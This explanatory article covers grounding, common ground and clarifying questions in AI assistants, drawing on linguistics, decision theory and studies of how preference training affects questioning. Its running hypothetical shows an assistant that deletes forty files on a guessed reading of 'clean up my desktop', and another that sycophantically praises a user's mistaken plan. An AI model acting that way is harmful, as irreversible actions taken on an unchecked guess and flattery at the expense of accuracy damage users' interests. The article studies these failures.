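# Clarifying questions and false common ground in AI assistants

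## How people establish that they understand each other

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. The assistant can misread what a person wants, and the person can misread the reply. Usually one of them notices and says so, and the misreading does little harm. Misreadings that neither notices do more harm, because both carry on as if they understood each other. Since the 1970s, philosophers, linguists and psychologists have studied how people guard against this, and researchers working on AI assistants have adopted many of their terms.

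Suppose a user types "clean up my desktop" to an assistant with access to their files. (The request comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave.) The assistant replies "Got it" and deletes forty files that the user wanted sorted into folders. People use "clean up" to mean either, and because the reply sounded like agreement, the user had no reason to step in until the files were gone.

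### Common ground

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation mutually take for granted. The psychologist Herbert Clark explains "mutually" in *Common Ground* (2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, using the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the plan to be common ground, each must expect the meeting, assume that the other expects it, and assume that both of them recognise this. If Maggy suspects that Ken never heard the time, she may stay at home even though she knows the plan.

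The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) defined the idea precisely in *Common Ground*. A proposition belongs to a group's common ground when every member accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, every member believes that the others accept it, every member believes that the others believe this, and so on indefinitely. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true, whether because one believes it, for the sake of argument, or to keep the conversation moving. A proposition is therefore common ground only if every participant takes it to be, so one person with a different reading is enough to exclude it, even if everyone else thinks it is shared.

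Nobody could check every statement in that definition, because the list is endless. Clark calculates that even if people stopped at the fourth level, two people would have to check 30 statements, three would have to check 120, and ten would have to check more than 11,000. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis had proposed that people can instead rely on a shared basis. This is an event, open to all of them, that indicates to each person that the fact is true and that the others have the same evidence. For Ken and Maggy, the basis is their spoken agreement.

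Some of what people share comes from belonging to the same community, such as speakers of a language or members of a profession, and some comes from experiences they have had together. Clark argues that chatbots have little of either because they have no biography and belong to no profession, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether to talk to one as a colleague. Current models know a great deal of physics, so the physicist's doubt must be about which of a colleague's unspoken assumptions the assistant will go by. In the desktop example, a colleague who had shared an office with the user for a year might know that the user never throws anything away, but the assistant has only the message, the files and perhaps some stored notes.

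### Grounding

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) showed that a speaker can utter the right sentence at the right time without adding its content to the common ground. Early models of conversation mostly assumed that the utterance was enough. In one example, Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear her, or he may hear "sleeping", think she means Diane, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. In the last case he has heard every word correctly and notices no problem, but his beliefs about the conversation have begun to differ from Ann's.

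People prevent this through grounding, which means establishing that one of them has understood what the other said. Clark and Schaefer divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and the first person registers that evidence. The phases are complete when both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant to a degree "sufficient for current purposes", a condition called the grounding criterion.

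A recorded British conversation illustrates the phases. One man asks another "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off work. The second man says "pardon", hears the question again, says "oh" and answers that it is only Friday and Monday. If he had named a monthly sum of money instead, he would have shown that he had misunderstood the question, and the first man could have corrected him. The two men can therefore tell that the question was understood only after the second man has answered and the first has not corrected him.

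In the desktop example, the user can make the same check only when it is too late, because the assistant's next step after "Got it" is the deletion, and only that step shows how it understood the request. People who are only talking can correct an answer to the wrong question in a few turns, but an assistant that can act on files may do something irreversible before the user sees the misunderstanding.

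How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, cite calls to British directory enquiries, in which customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, though few people would repeat gossip back in this way. By the same reasoning, a request that might involve deleting things calls for stronger evidence than a request for the name of a film.

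Clark and Brennan also explain why people make imprecise requests. Under their principle of least collaborative effort, people try to minimize the total work that speaker and listener do together. Perfect wording takes time, and the speaker may not know what the listener needs to hear, so it often takes less effort to say something approximate and let the listener help. On this account, "clean up my desktop" is an ordinary way to open a request, and the listener is expected to help specify it. Asking a question also takes effort, which people weigh against the consequences of a mistake.

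### Claiming to understand and showing it

Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence that a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples in the last column apply their list to the desktop.

| Evidence | What the listener does | The assistant and the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps listening without any sign of trouble | Little counterpart in a text chat |
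| Relevant next contribution | Goes on to what should come next | Starts moving files into folders |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" or "I see" | "Got it" |
| Demonstration | Shows what they took the speaker to mean | "I'll sort the files by type and delete nothing" |
| Display | Repeats the speaker's words | "Clean up your desktop" |

An acknowledgement such as "Got it" signals understanding without showing what the listener understood. The user can't tell from it whether the assistant took the request to mean sorting or deleting. A paraphrase would show which, and so would a correct next step, provided that a wrong one would do no damage.

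The ranking needs some adjustment for an assistant. Repeating the words is strong evidence when the exact words matter, as with a telephone number, but in the desktop case it would prove only that the message had arrived. Clark and Schaefer distinguish noticing an utterance, hearing it correctly and understanding what the speaker meant by it, and a typed request rarely fails at the first two. The relevant next contribution often shows more than its low rank suggests. When someone asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry and hears "about a hundred miles", the answer shows that the listener took the question to be about distance.

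Acknowledgements are still useful, and people give them often. In a count by the linguist Anna-Brita Stenström, cited by Clark and Schaefer, speakers explicitly acknowledged answers 41% of the time, and did so more often on the telephone (50%) than face to face (36%). They do this because silence is poor evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan argue that people who looked only for signs of trouble would often accept things they had little reason to accept.

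People ask clarifying questions to find out what someone meant before acting on the message. In one of the British recordings, a speaker asks what to do about "this boy", and the other checks by asking "Duveen?" before replying. The assistant could have asked whether to delete anything or only sort the files. Someone who asks a follow-up question assumes they understood the earlier message and wants more information. If the assistant had asked "Shall I do the downloads folder as well?", it would have sounded attentive but still deleted the forty files.

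Repair means correcting a misunderstanding after it has appeared. In another recording, a speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, and the partner names the building society's surveyor. The first speaker replies, "No, I meant", and asks who decides the selling price. Clarifying questions, follow-up questions, acknowledgements and repairs are all grounding acts, which are utterances that help speakers establish that they understand each other.

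People have to notice a problem in understanding before they can repair it. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, describe people as working together to understand a troublesome utterance when they are aware of the problem. A listener who finds no interpretation, or can't choose between two, knows that something is missing and can ask, but one who has settled on the wrong interpretation is unaware of the problem and must rely on the partner to notice it.

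Misunderstandings are harder to notice in typed conversation. Clark and Brennan compare media by the resources they offer for grounding, and a chat with an assistant is closest to what they call a terminal teleconference. Messages arrive in order with little delay and stay on the screen, but neither side can see a puzzled face or hear a hesitation. People may also make less effort to repair misunderstandings. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) reports a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a conversational program, either by text or through a human who spoke its words aloud. They began repairs less often by text, and less often still when they knew that a program had composed the words. The programs of 2016 were far cruder than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed,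 but the result suggests that assistants should not rely on users alone to notice misunderstandings.

### Accommodation

Speakers also add assumptions to the common ground without stating them. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that if someone says something that makes sense only against a certain background assumption, and that assumption is missing, it usually "springs into existence". He called this accommodation. He contrasted it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls is wrong and the count stays at three. In conversation, the shared assumptions tend to change so that what people say is acceptable, provided nobody objects.

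Most accommodation is harmless. In an example of Stalnaker's, Alice says that she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know that she had a sister, but he accepts this and the conversation continues. This is reasonable because Alice can be expected to know whether she has a sister, Bob has no reason to doubt her, and stopping to establish the point first would waste everyone's time.

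People can also accommodate a false premise, which is a false claim that a question or request takes for granted without asserting it. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier. He can correct her, or he can let it pass because she mentioned the drink only to identify the man. If he lets it pass, they proceed as if it were a martini, and their common ground now includes a claim that Bob doesn't believe. This does no harm while nothing depends on the drink. But if Alice then asks whether the man is fit to drive home, the answer depends on the premise, and she has good reason to think that Bob shares it, since he heard it and didn't correct her.

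Users put premises into their questions in the same way. Someone who asks the assistant how to restore files from last night's backup assumes there was a backup. If there was none and the assistant lists the usual steps, the user may delay trying other recovery methods until they no longer work.

### False common ground

False common ground occurs when people continue a conversation as if they agreed or understood each other, although they have interpreted something differently. It is close to what Stalnaker calls a defective context, in which the participants presuppose different things. He notes that all of them may believe the context is in good order. The idea applies to an assistant when it proceeds on one interpretation and the user on another, whether or not language models have beliefs.

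Not every difference between readings matters. Abbaschian offers a formal criterion. Let *M* be the meaning that the speaker wanted to convey and *M̂* the meaning that the listener reconstructed. A misunderstanding occurs when

*d*(*M*, *M̂*) ≥ *τ*,

where *d* measures how far apart the two meanings are and *τ* is the point at which the difference becomes material. Abbaschian sets that point by consequences: the difference counts if it would lead the listener to another action, commitment or conclusion than the speaker sought. If the user imagined folders by project and the assistant made folders by date, the user might not care. Deletion is well past any sensible threshold. Abbaschian gives neither *d* nor *τ* a numerical form, so the formula identifies what someone has to judge without supplying a way to measure it.

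The criterion doesn't cover whether anyone has noticed the misunderstanding, which distinguishes false common ground from other misunderstandings. Once the user sees the empty desktop and protests, the misunderstanding may take a long time to sort out, but the false common ground is gone because the two sides no longer act as if they agree.

False common ground can arise when the assistant wrongly believes it has understood the user, as in the desktop case, or wrongly accepts that the user has understood it. Suppose the assistant explains that deleting a file from a synchronised folder on one device deletes it from all of them. The user writes "makes sense, so I'll clear the folder off my laptop and keep the copies online", and the assistant replies "Great plan". The user has shown a misunderstanding, and the assistant has accepted it. If the user writes only "makes sense", there is no visible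 error, and the assistant would have to check for one. People do this when the stakes or the listener make it necessary. Clark and Brennan describe a father who, while teaching his five-year-old to work a machine, keeps testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood.

Open disagreement and factual error both differ from misunderstanding. If a user understands a proposal to delete old screenshots and refuses it, the user and the assistant disagree, but both know what they disagree about. If the user asks how much space the desktop files take up and the assistant gives the wrong figure, the assistant has understood the question but answered it incorrectly. The error can cause trouble later even though neither misunderstood the other.

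Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, is more closely related to false common ground. A sycophantic assistant may well produce false common ground, for instance by praising the plan to clear the synchronised folder. But an assistant can also understand a user perfectly and still flatter a bad idea. The assistant that deleted the forty files flattered nobody. It chose one reading of the request and acted on it, so making assistants less eager to please would not by itself have prevented the deletion.

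An assistant's habits of acknowledging, asking and correcting come largely from its training, which has several stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and picks up language, facts and the patterns of many kinds of conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with the kind of reply they want, so that it answers as an assistant instead of continuing the text in any plausible way. In preference optimisation, people, or a model standing in for them, choose between alternative replies to the same message, and developers adjust the assistant to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Some developers do this with a separate model that learns to score replies, while others use the comparisons directly. In the basic form of the method, the judges compare single replies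 and do not see how the conversation would have continued.

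## When a question is worth asking, and why training may discourage it

An assistant needs to check some requests to avoid mistakes such as deleting the wrong files, but checking every request would be tiresome. Decision theory gives a way to choose between asking and acting, and researchers applied it to software assistants long before current language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

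Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Acting is best when the program is nearly sure that the user wants the service, and doing nothing is best when it is nearly sure the user doesn't. Asking is best in between, because a needless question usually does less harm than a needless action. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should then require a higher probability before opening one.

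Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, extended this reasoning to grounding. They built spoken dialogue systems that weighed the drawbacks of asking now against those of resolving a misunderstanding later. In one example, a program for running slide presentations kept choosing the wrong action and the user kept correcting it. At first the program's best option was to confirm what the user meant, but after the third turn it was to look for the cause of the trouble. Horvitz and Paek (2000), in *Grounding Criterion*, used decision theory to make Clark and Schaefer's criterion explicit, so that a system could calculate how much understanding is sufficient for current purposes.

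### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

A simplified version of the calculation needs three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the likeliest reading of a request is correct, *L* the harm done by a wrong action, and *c* the cost of a question in the user's time and patience. A right action is worth 1. Acting on the likeliest reading is then worth, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Asking is worth 1 − *c*, assuming that the reply settles the matter and the assistant then does the right thing. Asking is therefore better when

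*c* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the missed success (worth 1) plus the damage *L*.

Suppose the assistant estimates an 80% chance that "clean up my desktop" means getting rid of the files. If it would only move them to the recycle bin, the user could restore them with some annoyance, so let *L* be 0.5. The threshold is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so a question is worth asking if its inconvenience is less than 30% of the value of a successful clean-up. If the assistant would erase the files permanently, let *L* be 9. The threshold rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2, and guessing is worth −1 on average. Leaving the desktop alone is worth 0, so it would be better than guessing. Asking would be better than either unless its inconvenience exceeded the full value of the clean-up.

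The rule also shows why an assistant shouldn't use a fixed confidence threshold to decide when to ask. If a question costs 0.1, the assistant should ask about the recycle bin whenever *p* is below about 93%, and about permanent deletion whenever *p* is below 99%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in games where a correct guess about an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. Its method prompted a language model to estimate the probability of each possibility, simulate the replies to each candidate question, and ask only if the expected improvement exceeded the cost. Across these games and two other tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It could still ask too many questions when the cost was high. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored −0.96 at the highest question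 cost, while never asking would have scored 0.

The assumption that the reply settles the matter can fail. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned models to decide when to ask and found that the decision improved quickly, but the final answers remained much less accurate even when the model had made the right choice. If the assistant acts correctly after a reply only with probability *r*, the condition for asking becomes

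*c* < (*r* − *p*)(1 + *L*).

With *r* at 95%, one threshold in the desktop example falls from 0.3 to 0.225 and the other from 2 to 1.5. If *r* were no higher than *p*, the question would only waste the user's time.

An error in *p* can do more damage. Suppose the true probability is 80% but the assistant puts it at 98%. For permanent deletion, its threshold falls from 2 to 0.2, so it would not ask a question that would reduce the outcome's value by 0.25. Yet asking would be worth 0.75 and guessing −1. As the estimate approaches certainty, the threshold approaches zero however large *L* is. An assistant that has settled on one wrong reading, like the listener Hirst and colleagues describe, is in this position. Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

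### Reducing uncertainty and improving the decision

An assistant often has several questions it could ask. One way to rank them is by expected information gain, the amount by which a reply would reduce uncertainty on average. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define it as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

*EIG*(*Q*) = *H*(*G*) − *E*[*H*(*G* | *Q*, *A*)].

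Here *G* is the user's goal, *Q* is the question and *A* is the reply. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when one possibility is certain, and for two possibilities it reaches its maximum of one bit when they are equally likely. *E* averages over the replies the user might give.

For the desktop, the uncertainty between deleting and sorting is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

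A clear answer to "Should I delete these files or sort them?" removes all of the assistant's uncertainty, so the question has an expected gain of 0.72 bits. If a quarter of users would reply "whatever makes it tidy" regardless of which they meant, the assistant would learn nothing from those replies, and the expected gain would fall to 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54 bits.

Information gain alone can favour the wrong question. If the assistant gives a 50% chance each to the user filing things by project or by date, asking which would gain one bit, more than asking about deletion, yet the user may hardly care which folders they get. Value of information fixes this by measuring how much the reply is expected to improve the decision. In the simplified desktop example, where the alternative to asking is guessing, the value of the deletion question is 0.3 or 2, the same as the thresholds above. The folder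 question is worth almost nothing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the approach to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and notes that theory predicts a question's value will depend on when it is asked. For example, a question about deletion is worth little after the files have been deleted.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared value of information with information gain on ambiguous factual questions, using a language model to play the user. With a small Llama model, the value-of-information method reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. Choosing questions by information gain led the model to ask up to nine, and its score stayed below 0.54 because it kept reducing uncertainty after the answers had stopped improving. The paper also shows that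 information gain is a special case of the value-of-information method, in which the goal is certainty about the user's intent instead of success at the task, and there is no penalty for asking questions.

A question has value of information only if the reply could improve a decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this exactly with Ask2Decide, a benchmark built from optimisation problems, where a solver can compute whether a question was worth asking. Many conversations involve no such decision, but *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that information can be worth pursuing even when nobody has specified its use. For example, an assistant helping someone write a memoir can't calculate which childhood story will matter.

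### Stating an assumption or answering every reading

The assistant can also say what it is about to do and give the user a chance to object. Paek and Horvitz call this grounding strategy "declare intention before action". In the desktop case, the assistant might write "I'm going to delete these forty files", wait briefly, and proceed if the user doesn't object. This takes less effort from the user than answering a question, but a user who isn't looking at the screen will miss the warning.

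Suppose that reading the warning costs 0.02, a question costs 0.1, and a user who sees a wrong plan stops it 90% of the time. With *p* still at 80%, the average values are:

| What the assistant does | Files go to the recycle bin (*L* = 0.5) | Files are gone for good (*L* = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without comment | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| States its plan, waits, then acts | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Asks first | 0.90 | 0.90 |

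Stating the plan is best when mistakes are reversible, and asking is best when they aren't, because even a 2% chance of an unnoticed wrong deletion is a serious risk. The numbers are illustrative, but the best option will change in the same way whenever silence might mean the user hasn't read the message.

When the user wants advice rather than action, the assistant can answer every reading of the request. If someone asks how to clean up a desktop, it can explain both how to sort files and how to delete them. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) calls this hedging and treats the length of the reply as a burden on the user. Suppose a reply covering one reading has a value of 1, and each extra reading lowers that by 0.05. Covering two readings is then worth 0.95, and covering five is worth 0.80. If asking a question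 lowers the value by 0.1, asking is better when there are more than three readings. The paper also distinguishes clarifying, which involves up to three questions, from interrogating the user with more, which it calls "completely irrational for the user to engage with".

Another option, which Horvitz recommended, is to minimise the harm a poor guess can do. He also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. An assistant that moved files to the recycle bin instead of erasing them would follow the same principle.

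### When it is right not to ask

The same reasoning can be used to argue against the claim that assistants ask too little. Most requests are clear enough, and many mistakes are easy to fix. Someone who wanted a limerick about a baseball bat and got one about the animal can simply say so. If *p* is 99% and *L* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.015, so almost any question would be a nuisance. A low rate of questions is therefore not evidence of a fault, but an assistant is at fault if it doesn't ask more often when requests are less clear or mistakes are more serious.

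Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found support for the objection when they let their simulated user correct a wrong answer. Their method then relied on corrections in place of some questions and needed only two to four questions and corrections in total. Its correctness was 0.56 to 0.57, slightly above its best score when the first answer ended the conversation. A simple calculation also supports the objection. If a correction lowers the value of the exchange by 0.3 and the user always makes one when needed, guessing at *p* = 80% has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, compared with 0.90 for asking.

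However, the simulated user was set up to correct any answer that missed its intent. If a real user notices only half of the wrong guesses, and each unnoticed one does harm of 0.5, the value of guessing falls to 0.82 and asking is better again. The objection therefore holds for visible mistakes but is weak for false common ground, where the user doesn't know that anything needs correcting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive simulated user and report that their method was robust to it, but they say the next step is to evaluate it with real users.

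### What a rater sees

The basic form of preference optimisation may not reward clarifying questions, even when they are worth asking, because the judges compare single replies. Herlihy and colleagues formalise the problem, with *θ* as the user's goal, *q* as the request and *a* as the reply. The objective of training on single replies is to maximise the expected value of *U*(*θ*, *q*, *a*), the usefulness of one reply. The user cares about *U*(*θ*, *C*), the usefulness of the whole conversation *C*. A clarifying question adds little to the usefulness of a single reply but may add a great deal to that of the conversation.

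A rater might compare two replies to "clean up my desktop", one saying that the assistant has removed the files and the other asking whether to delete or sort them. The rater doesn't know which the user meant but thinks removal is 80% likely. A completed job gets 1 point if it fits the request and 0 if it doesn't, so the guess scores 0.8 on average. The question gets 0.4 because it is sensible but hasn't cleaned up anything. Over the whole conversation, if asking takes 0.1 off the value of a correct result, the question is worth 0.9. The guess is worth an average of 0.7 if the removed files are in the recycle bin and −1 if they are gone for good. The rater has scored reasonably, but the scores train the assistant to guess.

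In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue that raters favour "complete but presumptuous answers" over clarifying questions, and suspect that this is why models often presuppose one reading of an ambiguous request. They propose that raters answer the clarifying question and see the assistant's next reply before judging.

Showing judges more of the conversation might not be enough if each one only picks a winner. Suppose ten users make the desktop request, and eight want the files removed while two want them sorted. After seeing both conversations, the eight could reasonably prefer the guess because it spared them a question. The guess would win by eight votes to two, and the tally would not show that two people had lost their files. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by counting how many users end up with the answer they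 expected, which gives the question ten and the guess eight. They award ties to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

Training on longer tasks, with a score for the final result, also removes the one-turn limit. But it rewards questions only if a person or simulated user is there to answer them.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

One-turn rewards are one of four explanations for why an assistant might fail to check that it has understood the user. More than one explanation can apply at once, but each predicts something that the others either don't predict or predict less strongly.

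If rewards based on a single turn discourage clarifying questions, a model should ask fewer of them after preference optimisation than before it. Rewarding the same model's replies for how the whole conversation turns out should make it ask more again. This should hold even for questions that nobody could find awkward, such as which of two files with the same name the user means.

Rewards for agreeableness would produce a different pattern. Raters may prefer replies that go along with them. Telling a user that last night's backup doesn't exist contradicts them, while asking "which file?" does not. An assistant trained this way would probably check least when checking means doubting the user, and would challenge a false premise more readily if the user attributed it to a colleague. Letting raters see later turns would help little if they still rewarded agreement.

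Deng and colleagues argue that training contains few questions, and that language models learn mainly to answer, with little guidance on when to ask. If they are right, a model should rarely ask questions even before preference optimisation, and a modest number of well-chosen examples should change its behaviour without changing the rewards. Su and Healey saw quick improvement after fine-tuning, which is consistent with this explanation, but examples could also override a reluctance that came from rewards.

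The remaining explanation is that the model fails to detect the ambiguity. If so, it should do badly even when asked directly whether a request has more than one reading, and it should be as confident about ambiguous requests as about clear ones. Telling it that a request is ambiguous should be enough to make it ask a clarifying question. A model that can list both readings when prompted, but otherwise picks one without comment, has a different problem. More computation alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above low, and they infer that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

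## Controlled comparisons with human speakers and training experiments

To find out whether training makes assistants skip questions, researchers need to know how often a person would have asked in the same situation and how the same model behaves before and after each stage of training. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. Their models are several generations old, so the rates they found are out of date, but their training experiments are still relevant to whether training is the cause.

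### Replacing one of the speakers

Shaikh and colleagues used 300 written conversations between two people, 100 from each of three collections. In the first, crowd workers gave emotional support to someone with a problem. In the second, teachers taught English in a chatroom, and in the third, one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to write, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and an instruction, such as to play a therapist, and collected its next message. They then set that message aside and continued with the human conversation, so the model always responded to the same context as the person.

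GPT-4 labelled the messages as follow-up questions, acknowledgements, clarifying questions or none of these, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own. Shaikh and colleagues borrow a test from Benotti and Blackburn that helps tell follow-up questions from clarifying questions by putting "O.K." in front. "O.K., shall I do the downloads folder as well?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up question. "O.K., do you mean delete them?" sounds odd, because the speaker claims to understand and then asks what was meant.

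The percentages of messages that contained each act, with GPT-3.5 as the model, were:

| Setting and speaker | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: people | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Emotional support: GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Teaching: people | 12.0 | 16.6 | 3.8 |
| Teaching: GPT-3.5 | 11.6 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion: people | 8.2 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
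| Persuasion: GPT-3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues put the average shortfall at 77.5%, the mean of their figures for follow-up questions (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarifying questions (84.8%, from the teaching setting alone). Weighting the three settings equally gives a similar average of about 73%, but larger differences between the acts: 48% for follow-up questions, 76% for acknowledgements and 95% for clarifying questions. The model hardly ever asked clarifying questions, though as a teacher it asked follow-up questions almost as often as people did.

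In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replied that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility. That reply would suit a head girl, a class representative or a child who had made up the title, so the student couldn't have told from it how the model had interpreted her words.

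Much of the shortfall has little to do with misreading, though. Shaikh and colleagues looked at cases in emotional support and teaching where the person had used a grounding act and the model had not, and sorted 132 of them by purpose. The person was acknowledging something to show empathy in 58 cases, asking a follow-up question in 52, and asking a clarifying question in only 22. The study also counted an acknowledgement only if the message contained nothing else, so "I understand that feeling" followed by a paragraph of advice did not qualify.

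### Asking at the same moments as people

A model could match the human rate and still ask at the wrong times. To test for this, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two parties agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of turns on which the model and the person made the same choice, and *p*ₑ is the share expected to match if each kept its own rate but picked its turns at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

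Correcting for chance agreement matters because these acts are uncommon. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. If both had chosen turns at random at these rates, they would have agreed 67% of the time, mostly because neither asked. Shaikh and colleagues found a kappa of 0.12, which corresponds to agreement on about 71% of turns. Kappa was 0.03 for acknowledgements and 0 for clarifying questions, because the model asked no clarifying questions.

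People don't agree closely on when to ask questions or give acknowledgements either. When two people who worked as therapists or counsellors each wrote the next message in the same 50 conversations, their kappas were 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifying questions, though the last figure is based on only four questions. A realistic target for a model is therefore well below 1. Comparing a model with a person by kappa also makes the person's choice the standard, even though the question might have worked just as well at another moment.

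### Measuring models at each stage of training

To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and repeated the test as training went on. They first fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a collection of example conversations, and saved ten versions along the way. Agreement with people showed no detectable trend across these versions. They then took the version that agreed best with people and ran preference optimisation on a dataset called UltraFeedback, again saving ten versions. Agreement fell as this training continued, with correlations between training steps and kappa of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

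Those correlations measure how steady the decline was, and they can be close to −1 even if the decline is small. For follow-up questions, the fine-tuned Mistral had a kappa of 0.18 and the preference-optimised one 0.15. For acknowledgements, the figures were 0.27 and 0.19. The ten versions also came from one training run, so they are not independent experiments.

A second comparison partly makes up for this by using versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences, with and without a separate scoring model. The table gives the rates in emotional support as percentages of messages, with kappa for clarifying questions in the last column.

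| Speaker | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| Llama 7B after pretraining | 15.6 | 15.3 | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B after fine-tuning | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B after direct preference optimisation | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| Llama 7B after preference optimisation with a scoring model | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
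| Mistral 7B after fine-tuning | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B after direct preference optimisation | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Preference optimisation cut follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter in all three comparisons. The rate of clarifying questions fell slightly in one comparison and rose in two, but the numbers are too small to show whether preference optimisation makes them rarer. The sample holds roughly 1,100 supporter messages, in which people asked about 34 clarifying questions, and the difference between 2.1% and 2.6% is five or six messages. Agreement with people about where to ask clarifying questions fell in every comparison, but this result also depends on a handful of matches.

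The preference data are a likely reason for the loss of follow-up questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. These figures include questions of any kind, even closing offers of more help, and a language model rated the replies. Still, a model trained on these pairs learns from data in which questions are more common in rejected replies. Questions were already rare in the fine-tuning examples, as the assistant asked one in only 11.83% of the UltraChat samples.

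Shaikh and colleagues also tried telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what people said, without overdoing it. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, which is 1.5 times as many as people asked. Their placement also improved, with kappa rising from 0.12 to 0.26, though it stayed below the 0.36 between two people. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2% of messages, or about 13, with a kappa of −0.017, the value it takes if none of the 13 fell on a turn where the human supporter had asked a clarifying question. Random placement would have produced less than half a match on average, so the result is hardly worse than chance, but it gives no sign that the model asked at the right times.

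### Comparisons with newer models

Several later experiments put current models in a human speaker's place. For *DigitalCoach*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded experts teaching novices to use programs such as Excel and Blender, then had six models write each of the coach's utterances in 18 complete sessions. The models could see the learner's screen as well as the conversation. More than 53% of each model's utterances told the learner to do something, compared with 26% of the human coaches'. Requests for information made up 8% of the coaches' utterances and less than 6% of each model's, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro when its prompt listed ways of coaching. GPT-5.4 never asked learners to clarify, explain or reflect on anything.

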